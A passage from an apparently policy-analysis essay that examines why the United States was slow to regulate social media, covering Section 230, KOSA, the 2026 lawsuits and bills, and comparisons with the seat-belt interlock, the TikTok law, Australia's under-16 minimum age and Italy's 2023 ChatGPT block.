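Legislators could still be avoiding rules because they expect opposition that isn't there. They often misjudge their voters. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron compared what American state politicians thought their constituents wanted on nine issues with what those constituents did want. Politicians of both parties overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans overestimated it more.

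One reason may be who contacts them. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed senior congressional staff for *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019) and found that those who relied more on business and conservative groups for information had a more distorted picture of what constituents wanted. A company's lobbyists can thus create the impression that users will object, even if users have said nothing.

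Better polls may not help legislators judge public opinion more accurately. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 American legislators to look at data on their constituents' opinions. Only 11% looked, and they became no more accurate about what their constituents thought.

In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people with high incomes, high levels of education and professional or managerial jobs had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than people with none of these advantages. Legislators and their staff mostly belong to the first group and spend their time with others like themselves, which is another reason they may underestimate how much the rest of the public wants AI safety rules.

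None of this research measured what politicians believe about users of chatbots or social media. Researchers could test this directly by asking legislators to estimate how many heavy users in their districts want more regulation, then comparing their guesses with a poll of those users. Without that comparison, the idea that legislators overestimate users' resistance is plausible but unproven.

It is still better supported than the idea that users themselves oppose regulation. That idea holds only for rules that would take away something users value, such as limits on teenagers' time online, and perhaps for a minority with strong emotional bonds to a chatbot. Judging by the 2026 polls, legislators have no good reason to fear a backlash from AI users over safety tests or independent standards. They have better reason to expect that such rules would win them few votes.

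## Why the United States was slow to regulate social media

The two federal laws that most shaped American social media date from 1996 and 1998, before Facebook, YouTube or Instagram existed. Congress has since held many hearings about the platforms but has passed no general law on how they design their products or use people's data. If users' resistance was a main cause of that delay, there should be evidence of it in the histories of individual bills.

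### Two laws from before the platforms

In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a defamatory message a user posted on one of its bulletin boards. The court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it removed some offensive posts. Four years earlier, its rival CompuServe had won a similar case because it did not check what people posted. A company that wanted to avoid lawsuits was therefore better off not moderating at all.

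Two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Chris Cox and the Democrat Ron Wyden, wrote a short provision to reverse this, which became Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Under Section 230, courts may not treat a website as the publisher of something another person posted, and the website keeps that protection if it takes down posts it finds objectionable. In 1997 a federal appeals court applied the protection to America Online, and other courts followed. In that case, a man had told the company about false posts that linked him to jokes about the Oklahoma City bombing, but the court protected the company anyway. For most of the next 25 years, someone harmed by a post could sue the person who wrote it but rarely the platform.

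The House approved Cox and Wyden's amendment by 420 votes to 4. Most Americans were not yet online, so attachment to social media did not influence the vote.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 requires websites to get a parent's permission before collecting personal data from a child under 13. Early versions would also have given some protection to older teenagers. Online businesses objected, and civil liberties groups feared that teenagers would need a parent's help to find information about contraception or abuse at home. Congress settled on 13. Ed Markey, who sponsored the bill in the House, later said he had known even then that this was too young.

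COPPA applies only to services aimed at children and to companies that actually know a user is under 13. A platform that asks new users for a date of birth and accepts whatever they type can usually say it did not know.

### Cambridge Analytica and the missing privacy law

In March 2018 British and American newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. About 270,000 people had used a personality quiz app made by the academic Aleksandr Kogan. Facebook had let apps collect data about their users' friends, so the app gathered information on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never heard of the quiz. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, which later worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

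Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to Congress that April. In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion, about a month of its revenue. It was by far the largest privacy penalty any company had faced. The commissioners approved the deal three to two, and the two dissenters objected that Facebook could keep collecting and using data much as before. The FTC could demand the money only because Facebook had broken a 2012 settlement with it. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first privacy offence.

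Congress could have given the FTC that power in a general privacy law. It came closest with the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022, which a House committee approved 53 to 2. Members disagreed about whether a federal law should replace stronger state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, objected that the bill would weaken protections in her home state, California, and the House never voted on it. Her objection that the bill protected people too little suggests that she was not acting out of fear of annoying Facebook's users.

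States could still use their own consumer laws, though slowly. In *'No corporation is too powerful'*, Hendricks (2026) reports that a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion in October 2026 for misleading Facebook users about privacy and other matters. The judge pointed to 26 deceptive statements over more than 11 years. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, for example, Facebook promised to tell people when apps had misused their data, but it notified users of only two apps out of thousands. Meta has signalled that it will appeal, and Raúl Torrez, the state's attorney general, thinks the appeal could take three or four years. The final decision may therefore come more than a decade after the scandal.

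### Frances Haugen and the Kids Online Safety Act

In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing reports based on internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before she left. In a slide from 2019, the company's researchers wrote that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that this figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It also said that among girls who struggled with the other issues in the survey, such as loneliness and anxiety, more said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

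Although a survey like this cannot establish that Instagram caused anyone's problems, it showed that Facebook had studied the subject and kept the results private. That angered senators of both parties when Haugen testified in October. Culpepper and Thelen would expect such a revelation to weaken the political protection a company gets from its users.

The following February, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Marsha Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in the Senate. It would place a duty of care on platforms to prevent certain harms to minors. Digital rights and LGBT groups feared that state officials would use this duty to make platforms hide material about sexuality. In early 2024 the sponsors revised the bill so that only the FTC could enforce the duty, and several LGBT groups dropped their opposition.

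Parents whose children had died after being harmed online became KOSA's best-known supporters. Some young users lobbied against it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) brought about 300 high-school students to Congress in July 2024 to argue that the bill would censor information teenagers need.

Days later the Senate passed KOSA, together with an update to COPPA, by 91 votes to 3. A House committee approved a weaker version that September, but Republican leaders never scheduled a vote in the full House. The Speaker, Mike Johnson, said he supported the bill's aim but worried about its effect on free speech. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

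Only three senators voted against KOSA, though most adults in senators' states use social media. More would probably have opposed it if they had expected those users to vote against them for supporting it.

### How lawsuits got past Section 230

Section 230 blocks claims that treat a platform as the publisher of someone else's post. Lawyers for injured users therefore needed a claim that did not depend on what anyone had posted.

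Plaintiffs found a way around Section 230, which shields platforms from being treated as the publisher of what their users post, in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). The parents of two young men who had died in a high-speed car crash sued the maker of Snapchat over a filter that displayed how fast a user was moving. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead, reasoning that Snap, like any manufacturer, had a duty to design a reasonably safe product, and that this duty was separate from its role as a publisher.

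Thousands of families, school districts and states then brought similar cases against the main platforms. Under this approach, a lawyer can argue that an endless feed, videos that play automatically and constant notifications would keep a child awake at night whatever the videos were about. The lawyer cannot argue that Instagram should have removed a particular video, such as one about dieting.

A jury first accepted the argument in Los Angeles on 25 March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and had been on social media "all day long" as a child. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that, because of Section 230, jurors had to disregard the content she had seen. The jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and had failed to warn users of the danger.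 It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

Kaley's lawyers had to show that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming her. They did not have to prove that social media was the only cause of her problems, or even the main one. Meta blamed her turbulent home life. Two of the 12 jurors consistently sided with the companies, but California requires only nine jurors to agree in a civil case.

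The verdict may not survive. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* describes a motion in which Meta argued that Kaley was addicted to what other people had posted, not to the platforms themselves. The argument has some merit, because people wouldn't keep scrolling through an endless feed if it had no posts. The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict in June. But in 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in a related group of cases, partly accepted the companies' view. She allowed claims about weak parental controls and age checks, but held that Section 230 protected the companies from claims about endless feeds. An appeals court could also accept that view, at least in part.

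Meta filed its appeal on 7 July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and YouTube filed on 13 July. Both companies still had to submit their detailed arguments.

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta for violating state consumer law. Torrez had accused Meta of hiding the harm its apps did to children. Section 230 offers much less protection against such a claim, because it covers other people's posts and not a company's own statements about its product. In August a judge ruled that Meta was a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million towards state programmes (Moon, 2026, *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*). Meta has said it will appeal against the jury's verdict.

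The two sums total $942 million, or about six days of profit for a company that made roughly $60 billion in 2025. Investors seemed unconcerned, according to the Associated Press's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

A much larger settlement followed on 26 August. Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) describes how 29 states sued Meta in 2023 over features that they said addicted children, after the 2021 newspaper reports prompted an investigation. One week into the first trial, Meta agreed to pay 47 states $17 billion, or up to about $18 billion according to other outlets. Either figure is about a month of Meta's revenue, as the 2019 federal penalty was, but this time the company also agreed to product changes, including age checks, daily time limits for teenagers and no notifications during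 school hours.

Most state attorneys general are elected, and the 47 who took action against Meta came from both parties. They evidently did not expect Instagram's users to vote them out for it.

### The rival bills of 2026

While these cases were under way, Congress tried again. On 29 June 2026 the House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act by 267 votes to 117. House leaders used a fast procedure meant for uncontroversial bills. It requires the support of two-thirds of the members voting, which the bill exceeded by only 11 votes. Stanciuc (2026), in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, calls the vote the first by the full House on children's online safety.

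The KIDS Act contains a version of KOSA that replaces the duty of care with a requirement that platforms have "reasonable policies" against a shorter list of harms. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) reports that an industry source considered this standard more familiar to companies. NetChoice, a trade group for technology firms, disliked both bills but called the House version a real effort to improve on the Senate's. Fifteen children's and medical groups supported the KIDS Act, so it was more than a concession to industry.

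Senator Blumenthal had already called the House text "dead in the Senate", and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, thought it would help companies get lawsuits thrown out. Frank Pallone, the bill's Democratic negotiator in the House, replied that the bill left states free to pass stronger laws, including a duty of care.

On 5 August the Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own package, which included KOSA with the duty of care. Birnbaum (2026), in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, reports that platform lobbyists opposed it as a threat to free speech. Both packages also contained rules on children's use of AI chatbots.

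Meta's settlement three weeks later gave legislators a third model. Roll Call's *Social media debate shaken up by Meta settlement* (2026) compares it with the two bills.

| | House bill (KIDS Act) | Senate bill (KOSA) | Meta's settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main obligation | Reasonable policies against listed harms | Duty of care to prevent listed harms | Specific limits on features |
| Harms or features covered | Threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling, financial deception | A longer list that includes eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety | Time spent, notifications, "like" counts, personalised feeds |
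| Age checks on social media | Not explicitly required | Not explicitly required | Required |
| Who must comply | Many online platforms | Many online platforms | Meta only, for ten years |

Meta now has a reason to want rules that apply to all platforms. If it limits teenagers to two hours a day and TikTok does not, some of them will switch to TikTok. Holt (2026) reports in *Meta will pay up to $18 billion to settle states' lawsuit* that the company called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt time limits too.

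Just before Congress left for the election campaign, Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. KOSA had 76 co-sponsors, so it would very likely have passed an ordinary vote, but Senate leaders would have had to find time for one.

Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reports that in October the duty of care divided members of the two chambers, with some refusing any bill that lacked it and others refusing any bill that included it. Erin Houchin, a Republican, still hoped to add a minimum age of 16 to a compromise after the election. In September, a committee had replaced that age limit in her earlier bill with a requirement that parents consent before platforms process the data of users under 16.

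No compromise appears to have passed by early December 2026. Bills still unfinished when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, as KOSA did two years earlier.

### Whether social media harms adolescents

Legislators may also have held back because researchers disagree about how much harm there is to prevent.

In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media caused much of the decline in teenagers' mental health since about 2012. In a federal survey, the share of American high-school girls who said they had felt persistently sad or hopeless rose from 36% in 2011 to 57% in 2021. But much else changed over that decade, including the arrival of a pandemic, so the timing alone is little evidence that smartphones and social media caused the rise.

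Better evidence comes from Facebook's first years, when it opened to one college after another. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, 2022) compares how students' answers to a national health survey changed at colleges that had just got Facebook with how they changed at colleges that didn't have it yet. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. Unlike the experiments in which one person quits, this study measures the effect of a whole community joining. Its subjects were all college students, though, and Facebook in 2005 had no endless feed or short videos.

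Studies that follow the same children over time can help show whether social media use or depression came first. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) tracked nearly 12,000 American children for three years from the age of nine or ten. When a child's social media use rose, symptoms of depression tended to be higher a year later, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. This counts against the idea that unhappy children simply go online more. Something else, such as trouble at school, could still have caused both.

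Sceptics point out that the average effects are small. In *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents and found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing. Regularly eating potatoes had a similar association with wellbeing. Haidt and others object that the analysis combines television with Instagram, and boys with girls, who seem to be more vulnerable to social media.

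In 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments on reducing or increasing social media use and found an average effect he could not distinguish from zero. Few of the participants were under 18. Haidt and Zach Rausch replied that Ferguson had mixed breaks of a day, when people may feel worse because they miss their phones, with breaks of several weeks, which tend to help.

In 2023, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research and concluded that it did not show that social media was changing adolescents' health across the population. But the committee described specific harms and called for industry standards to reduce them.

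The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Suppose an app lowers the wellbeing of one teenager in ten by half a standard deviation, which is a serious effect, and doesn't affect the rest. The average effect is only 0.05 standard deviations, about as small as many of these studies find. So a jury could be right that Instagram badly harmed Kaley even if it didn't harm most of her classmates.

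Social media probably harms some adolescents, but nobody has yet shown that it caused most of the rise in their distress. The evidence is weakest for children under 16, the group that matters most, because hardly any experiments include them.

This uncertainty seems to have influenced the bills. The House bill covers drug dealers and sexual predators who use social media to reach children, dangers that nobody seriously disputes. The Senate bill also covers depression and anxiety, where the science is contested. Meta relied on the same doubts after the Los Angeles verdict, when it said that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". But the dispute cannot explain why Congress passed no privacy law, because the case for one does not depend on whether Instagram causes depression.

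### The same apps in Europe and Britain

The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, and the European Parliament approved it in July 2022 by 539 votes to 54. The strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so popularity brings more regulation. These platforms must assess the risks they create, including those to children's mental health, take steps to reduce them, and pay for independent audits. They must also offer a feed that is not based on profiling, and no platform may show minors advertising based on profiling. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide revenue. It first used this power in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million.

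Britain took longer to pass its Online Safety Act. The government proposed a duty of care in April 2019, partly in response to the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen a lot of material about self-harm on Instagram and Pinterest. Parliament passed the bill in September 2023, after three changes of prime minister and a long argument about free speech, and it became law that October. To satisfy critics, ministers dropped a requirement that platforms deal with material that was legal but harmful to adults. They kept the duties towards children, which took effect in July 2025. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide revenue.

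Facebook and Instagram each had about 250 million monthly users in the EU when the Digital Services Act became law, which suggests that users' attachment to a platform is not enough to stop legislation.

British users did object when age checks began in July 2025. More than 500,000 people signed a petition to repeal the Online Safety Act, and many downloaded software that hid their location to avoid the checks. Legislators who expected complaints would have been right, but the complaints came nearly two years after the vote, and the government refused to repeal the law.

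Facebook had been open to the public since 2006, so Europe and Britain were also slow to regulate social media. Users' attachment to social media might have delayed all three by several years, and comparing them with each other would not reveal that. But the comparison does imply that something else must explain the additional delay in the United States.

Several differences may explain why the United States regulated social media more slowly than Europe. Since 2000, EU law has protected a website from liability for users' posts only until it learns that they are illegal, which is weaker protection than Section 230 gives in the United States. European courts allow proportionate limits on speech that American courts would probably reject. A British government with a majority can usually get its bills through Parliament, whereas an American bill needs the agreement of two chambers and normally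 the president. The largest platforms are also American companies, so European politicians had fewer jobs and donations to lose by regulating them.

### Which causes mattered most

Divided government explains very little of the delay. Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress when the Cambridge Analytica story broke, and Democrats held all three when Haugen testified, but neither party used the opportunity to regulate. In 2026 the House and Senate failed to agree on children's safety even though Republicans controlled both.

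The parties disagreed about what was wrong with social media. Many Republicans thought platforms removed too many conservative posts, while many Democrats thought they left up too much false information. In 2020 both Donald Trump and Joe Biden called for the repeal of Section 230, but for nearly opposite reasons, so no law resulted. Children's safety drew support from both parties partly because it avoided this disagreement.

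Section 230 mattered more, though mainly in the courts, where for years it stopped most cases before companies had to hand over internal documents or face a jury. Once lawyers found a way round it, Meta accepted time limits and age checks that Congress had not managed to require. But Section 230 did not prevent Congress from legislating, and in 2018 Congress narrowed it so that people could sue websites that helped sex traffickers.

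The strongest legal obstacle was the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the Communications Decency Act's ban on indecent material online because it restricted adults as well as children. In 2011 it rejected a California law against selling violent video games to minors. When states such as Arkansas, Ohio and California passed laws to protect children online, NetChoice sued, and federal judges blocked many of them. The courts have since become somewhat more accepting of age checks, and in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornographic websites.

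These state laws are strong evidence that legislators were not too afraid of users to act. State politicians answer to the same users as members of Congress, and many voted for rules that users would notice, such as age checks and parental consent. Those rules were stopped mostly by judges, and federal judges are not elected.

People with no stake in the companies' profits also worried about free speech. The ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, have often criticised the platforms, yet they opposed KOSA. But constitutional doubts cannot explain the whole delay, because they apply much less to a privacy law.

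Lobbying is harder to assess because it rarely leaves clear evidence of its effect. Meta alone spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, the year that KOSA died in the House. Lobbying did not stop the Senate from passing the bill 91 to 3, but it may have influenced the few leaders who decide, less visibly, whether a bill gets a vote. The companies also did better in the House in 2026, when drafters removed the duty of care from the bill, saying they feared that courts would reject it. They may have meant this, but the industry also wanted the change, and an outsider cannot tell which reason counted for more.

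The House bill helps test whether users' attachment to social media slowed regulation. It would block private messages for children under 13 and disappearing messages for teenagers under 17, which young users would notice immediately. A duty of care would be less obvious to them because it is an obligation on companies. If legislators mainly feared users, they should have removed the limits on messages and kept the duty. They did the reverse, which fits resistance from companies, or concern about the courts, much better. The removal of Houchin's age limit is some evidence that legislators did fear users, since a ban for everyone under 16 would have been the most noticeable rule. But courts might also have struck down the ban, and parents who answer surveys tend to favour strict rules for children.

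American internet users have defeated legislation at least once. In January 2012 Wikipedia shut its English site for a day in protest at two bills against online piracy, and Google said that 7 million people had signed its petition against them. Within two days, congressional leaders had shelved both bills. Users feared losing websites they relied on, and legislators who remember the episode may still be wary of provoking them. However, companies and campaigners had actively mobilised users against bills that already existed. Nothing similar happened with KOSA, where the protest by the 300 students was one of the more visible by young users.

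Users' attachment to social media may have had more influence in keeping some bills from being written at all. Almost all serious proposals since 2021 concern minors, who cannot vote. Congress has not come close to passing a time limit for adults or a ban on endless feeds, although *Digital Addiction* and the collective trap experiments suggest that many adults would like help to use social media less. Politicians may have assumed that adults would resent such rules. They may equally have thought that adults should decide for themselves or that the First Amendment prohibited such rules, and nobody has interviewed enough of them to find out.

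Users' resistance was therefore probably not a main cause of the delay in protecting children. The bills Congress voted on were popular with adults and won those votes easily, but they stalled because of a few leaders, a single senator or a disagreement between the chambers. Constitutional doubts and company lobbying help explain why those few people would not give way. On privacy, the main obstacles were disputes over the rights of states and of individuals who wanted to sue. Users' attachment to the platforms may be one reason Congress hardly tried to limit how adults use them, but the evidence for this is thin.

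## What happened when governments restricted popular products

Congress has hardly tried to limit how adults use social media, so nobody knows how angry they would have been. But governments have sometimes taken a popular product away or made it more annoying to use. If users' attachment to a product prevents regulation, these restrictions should meet the strongest resistance and seldom last.

### The car that would not start

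In the early 1970s most Americans did not wear seat belts, although new cars had them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for cars, required manufacturers to equip 1974 models with either an automatic restraint, such as airbags, or an *interlock*. The interlock stopped the engine from starting until everyone in the front had buckled up. Most manufacturers chose the interlock.

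Drivers hated the seat belt interlock. It used weight to detect passengers, so a bag of groceries on the front seat could keep a car from starting. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* reports that manufacturers had only about six months to prepare, and that faults sometimes caused problems even for drivers who had fastened their belts. According to the law professor Jerry Mashaw, Congress received more letters about the interlock than about the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when President Nixon had the Watergate prosecutor fired.

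The letters worked. According to *Time*'s *A No to Belts and Bags*, House members were impressed by the volume and vehemence of the mail when they voted 339 to 49 to abolish the requirement. Later in 1974 Congress prohibited NHTSA from requiring either an interlock or a continuous buzzer. The replacement was a warning light and a chime that lasted four to eight seconds, according to the National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004).

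Many owners had disconnected their interlocks before Congress acted, but the devices still seem to have increased belt use. Automotive Fleet reports that in a later survey, people in cars from 1974 and 1975 wore belts more often than people in newer models, a difference NHTSA attributed to the interlocks.

This is strong evidence that users can defeat a safety rule. Company lobbying is a poor explanation for the rule's defeat, because the interlock spared manufacturers from installing airbags, which they liked even less. In 1971 Ford's leaders went to the White House to ask for relief from the airbag requirement.

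The defeat also constrained later regulation. When the National Academies reviewed the subject three decades later, the 1974 law still barred NHTSA from requiring more effective belt reminders, and about 42,000 people were dying on American roads each year. Congress did not relax the law until 2012.

But drivers objected to the interlock rule more than to seat belts in general. In a later survey that The Day describes, more than 80% favoured stronger reminders and only 32% favoured an interlock. From 1984, states began to fine people who did not wear belts. Many Americans resented those laws too, but the fines, unlike the interlock, did not stop their cars from starting. Today about nine in ten front-seat occupants wear belts.

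### The law against TikTok

TikTok said it had 170 million American users in early 2024. The House was then considering a bill that would bar TikTok from American app stores and web hosting unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. Supporters feared that the Chinese government could obtain Americans' data or influence what they watched.

On 7 March TikTok showed users a full-screen warning that Congress was planning a total ban, with a button for calling their representative. The calls overwhelmed some offices, and staff reported that many callers were children. A House committee approved the bill that afternoon, 50 to 0. Several members said the calls had confirmed their fear that TikTok could be used to influence American politics.

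The full House passed the bill six days later by 352 votes to 65. In April Congress put a revised version into a package of military aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan, and President Biden signed it. ByteDance had until 19 January 2025 to sell.

TikTok's campaign failed even though its users cared enough to call Congress. Legislators could discount the calls because the company had prompted them and some callers were too young to vote. Legislators could also tell adult users that the app would stay available if ByteDance sold it.

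Support for a ban fell as the prospect of losing TikTok became more real. In Pew's surveys, 50% of American adults supported a ban in March 2023, and 32% did in the summer of 2024. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025. By then two Democratic senators who had voted for the April package, Chuck Schumer and Ed Markey, were asking for more time. Hundreds of thousands of TikTok users had joined RedNote, another Chinese app, some of them in protest.

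TikTok went offline on the evening of 18 January and returned the next day, after President-elect Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement. On taking office, he told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He extended that order four times, and Congress did little to stop him, although the law allowed only one extension, of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was already under way.

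In January 2026 a new joint venture took over TikTok's American app. The software company Oracle and two investment firms, Silver Lake and MGX, each own 15% of the venture, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. The law therefore changed who controls the app, though a year late, but users lost access for less than a day.

Users' attachment probably contributed to the delay. Trump had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, but he later joined it and credited it with helping him win over young voters. If he delayed the ban for that reason, he was protecting a popular product without its users having to call him, which is the passive deference that researchers find hard to observe. But he may have had other reasons. Jeff Yass, one of the Republican Party's largest donors, co-founded a firm with a big stake in ByteDance, and TikTok became part of Trump's trade negotiations with China.

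India's government banned TikTok in June 2020, soon after 20 Indian soldiers died in a border clash with China. The app had roughly 200 million users in India, more than it later had in the United States, yet the ban has lasted. TikTok's popularity did not protect it when the public was angry with China and users could soon switch to similar short videos on Instagram and YouTube.

### Australia's minimum age

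Australia's law requires social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16, who cannot vote, from holding accounts. It carries no penalties for children or their parents. It passed the House of Representatives 102 to 13 and the Senate 34 to 19 in November 2024, as AP reported, and took effect on 10 December 2025. *Evaluation of the Social Media Minimum Age on Australian Young People* estimates that about 1.19 million young people stood to lose accounts.

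Monash University's *4 in 5 Australian adults support social media ban for kids* reports that 79% of the 1,598 adults surveyed supported the law as it came into force. Support was lowest among people aged 18 to 24, at 72%.

Australia's under-16 social media restrictions were much less popular among the people they affected. *Young Australians back under-16 social media curbs* (Tarre, 2026) reports that 47% of 1,077 people aged 12 to 24 supported the restrictions and 31% opposed them. But in the same survey, more than half of those young enough to be affected were opposed, according to *More young people like social media ban than oppose it* (Dudley-Nicholson). This matches Pew's American surveys, in which teenagers were far less supportive than adults of limits on teenagers.

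#### How many children left

*Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, reports that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and had blocked over 300,000 more by early March. Meta (2026) says that it had removed access to more than 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts by the end of June.

The 4.7 million accounts amount to about four for each young person affected, because many children had accounts on several platforms and some of those accounts were inactive. The number of children who still had an account is a better measure of the restriction's effect.

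eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect and again three months later. The share with at least one account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who used social media at all, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, according to eSafety (2026).

Among children who still had accounts, most had not needed to work around the rule. Half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said it had wrongly estimated that they were old enough. Some evaded the rule deliberately, most often by listing their age as 16 or over, which 37% did. Fewer used software that hides their location.

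In the six weeks before the law took effect, 75% of the 10- to 15-year-olds surveyed in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* intended to continue using social media. The sample was mostly urban and fairly well off.

*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), an independent study that followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 16, found little change in how much they used the platforms. After three months, over 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms. Between 15% and 19% reported using a fake account, and between 6% and 11% reported using a private browser.

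Barnes and colleagues estimated the law's effect with a *regression discontinuity* design, which compares people just below a cut-off with people just above it. A boy of 15 years and 11 months is much like a boy of 16 years and one month, except that the law applies only to the younger one. If the law reduced social media use, use should jump at 16. They found no clear jump in either daily use or time spent.

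The law may still have had an effect. The planned sample was large enough to detect a very large difference, such as 45% of one group using social media daily against 90% of the other, but the study could easily have missed a smaller one. Daily use among 14- and 15-year-olds did fall, from 78% to 69%, while among those over 16 it rose from 80% to 89%. The design also cannot capture changes that affect both sides of the cut-off. If a 16-year-old uses Snapchat less because younger friends have left, the two groups will look more alike and the law's effect will seem smaller than it is.

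Other evidence suggests that the law has hardly reduced use. *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites data published in August showing that teenagers' use of TikTok fell by one percentage point.

#### Whether the trap loosened

Supporters of the law hoped it would free children from the collective trap, in which each child stays on a platform because the others do. That requires children to believe that others are leaving. In eSafety's surveys, the share of children who said most children their age used social media fell from 85% to 74%, and the share who said children without it were missing out fell from 43% to 36%. Fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed.

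These changes are modest, but they came while most children were still on the platforms. Children's estimates of how many others used the platforms fell further than actual use did, perhaps because children kept hearing from adults and the news that accounts were being removed. This shift in beliefs could help the law if more children then leave, or it could fade once they notice that their friends are all still there.

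Parents also became less aware of their children's social media use. A third of the parents surveyed did not know that their child had used social media in the past four weeks, up from 23% before the law. Some of these parents may support the law partly because they think it works better than it does.

#### Why the law has survived

Parental support was almost unchanged after three months, at 68%. The Australian Government responded to the evasion by announcing, in *Stronger powers and double the penalties for world-leading social media law*, that it would double the maximum fine for companies to A$99 million and give eSafety more power to gather evidence. By October the regulator was preparing cases over Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, but it had not filed any.

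The main threat to the law has come through the courts. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) describes two constitutional challenges that the High Court heard in November, one from Reddit and one from a rights group, the Digital Freedom Project. Two 15-year-olds had joined the group's case but withdrew because they risked having to pay legal costs.

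Other governments are following Australia without waiting for better results. Barnes and colleagues report that Britain announced plans in June 2026 to stop platforms from serving under-16s, and that France's National Assembly had passed a minimum age of 15. Denmark, Spain, Poland, Slovenia and Malaysia were considering similar laws. Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16* (2026) found that nearly six in ten U.S. adults support a ban.

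Restricting a popular product has thus been popular in Australia, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that people's attachment to a product blocks regulation. But the law has taken little away from users so far. Its real political test will come if platforms start to check everyone's age strictly, because more than a million children might then complain to their parents, and millions of adults would have to prove their age.

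### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, which had acted against Replika two months earlier, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. The authority objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, and users who had come to rely on the four-month-old chatbot suddenly lost access.

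Many Italians looked for ways around the block. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italians searched more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country. It also found that use of bridges, the unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that disguises where its users are, rose on the first working day after the block and stayed high.

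Researchers used the block to measure how much ChatGPT helped people at work. They used records from GitHub, where programmers store and share code, to compare programmers in Italy with those in countries where ChatGPT was still available. If output fell by 6% in Italy and rose by 2% elsewhere, for example, they would estimate that the block reduced Italian output by about 8 percentage points. This assumes that Italian output would otherwise have followed the same trend as output elsewhere.

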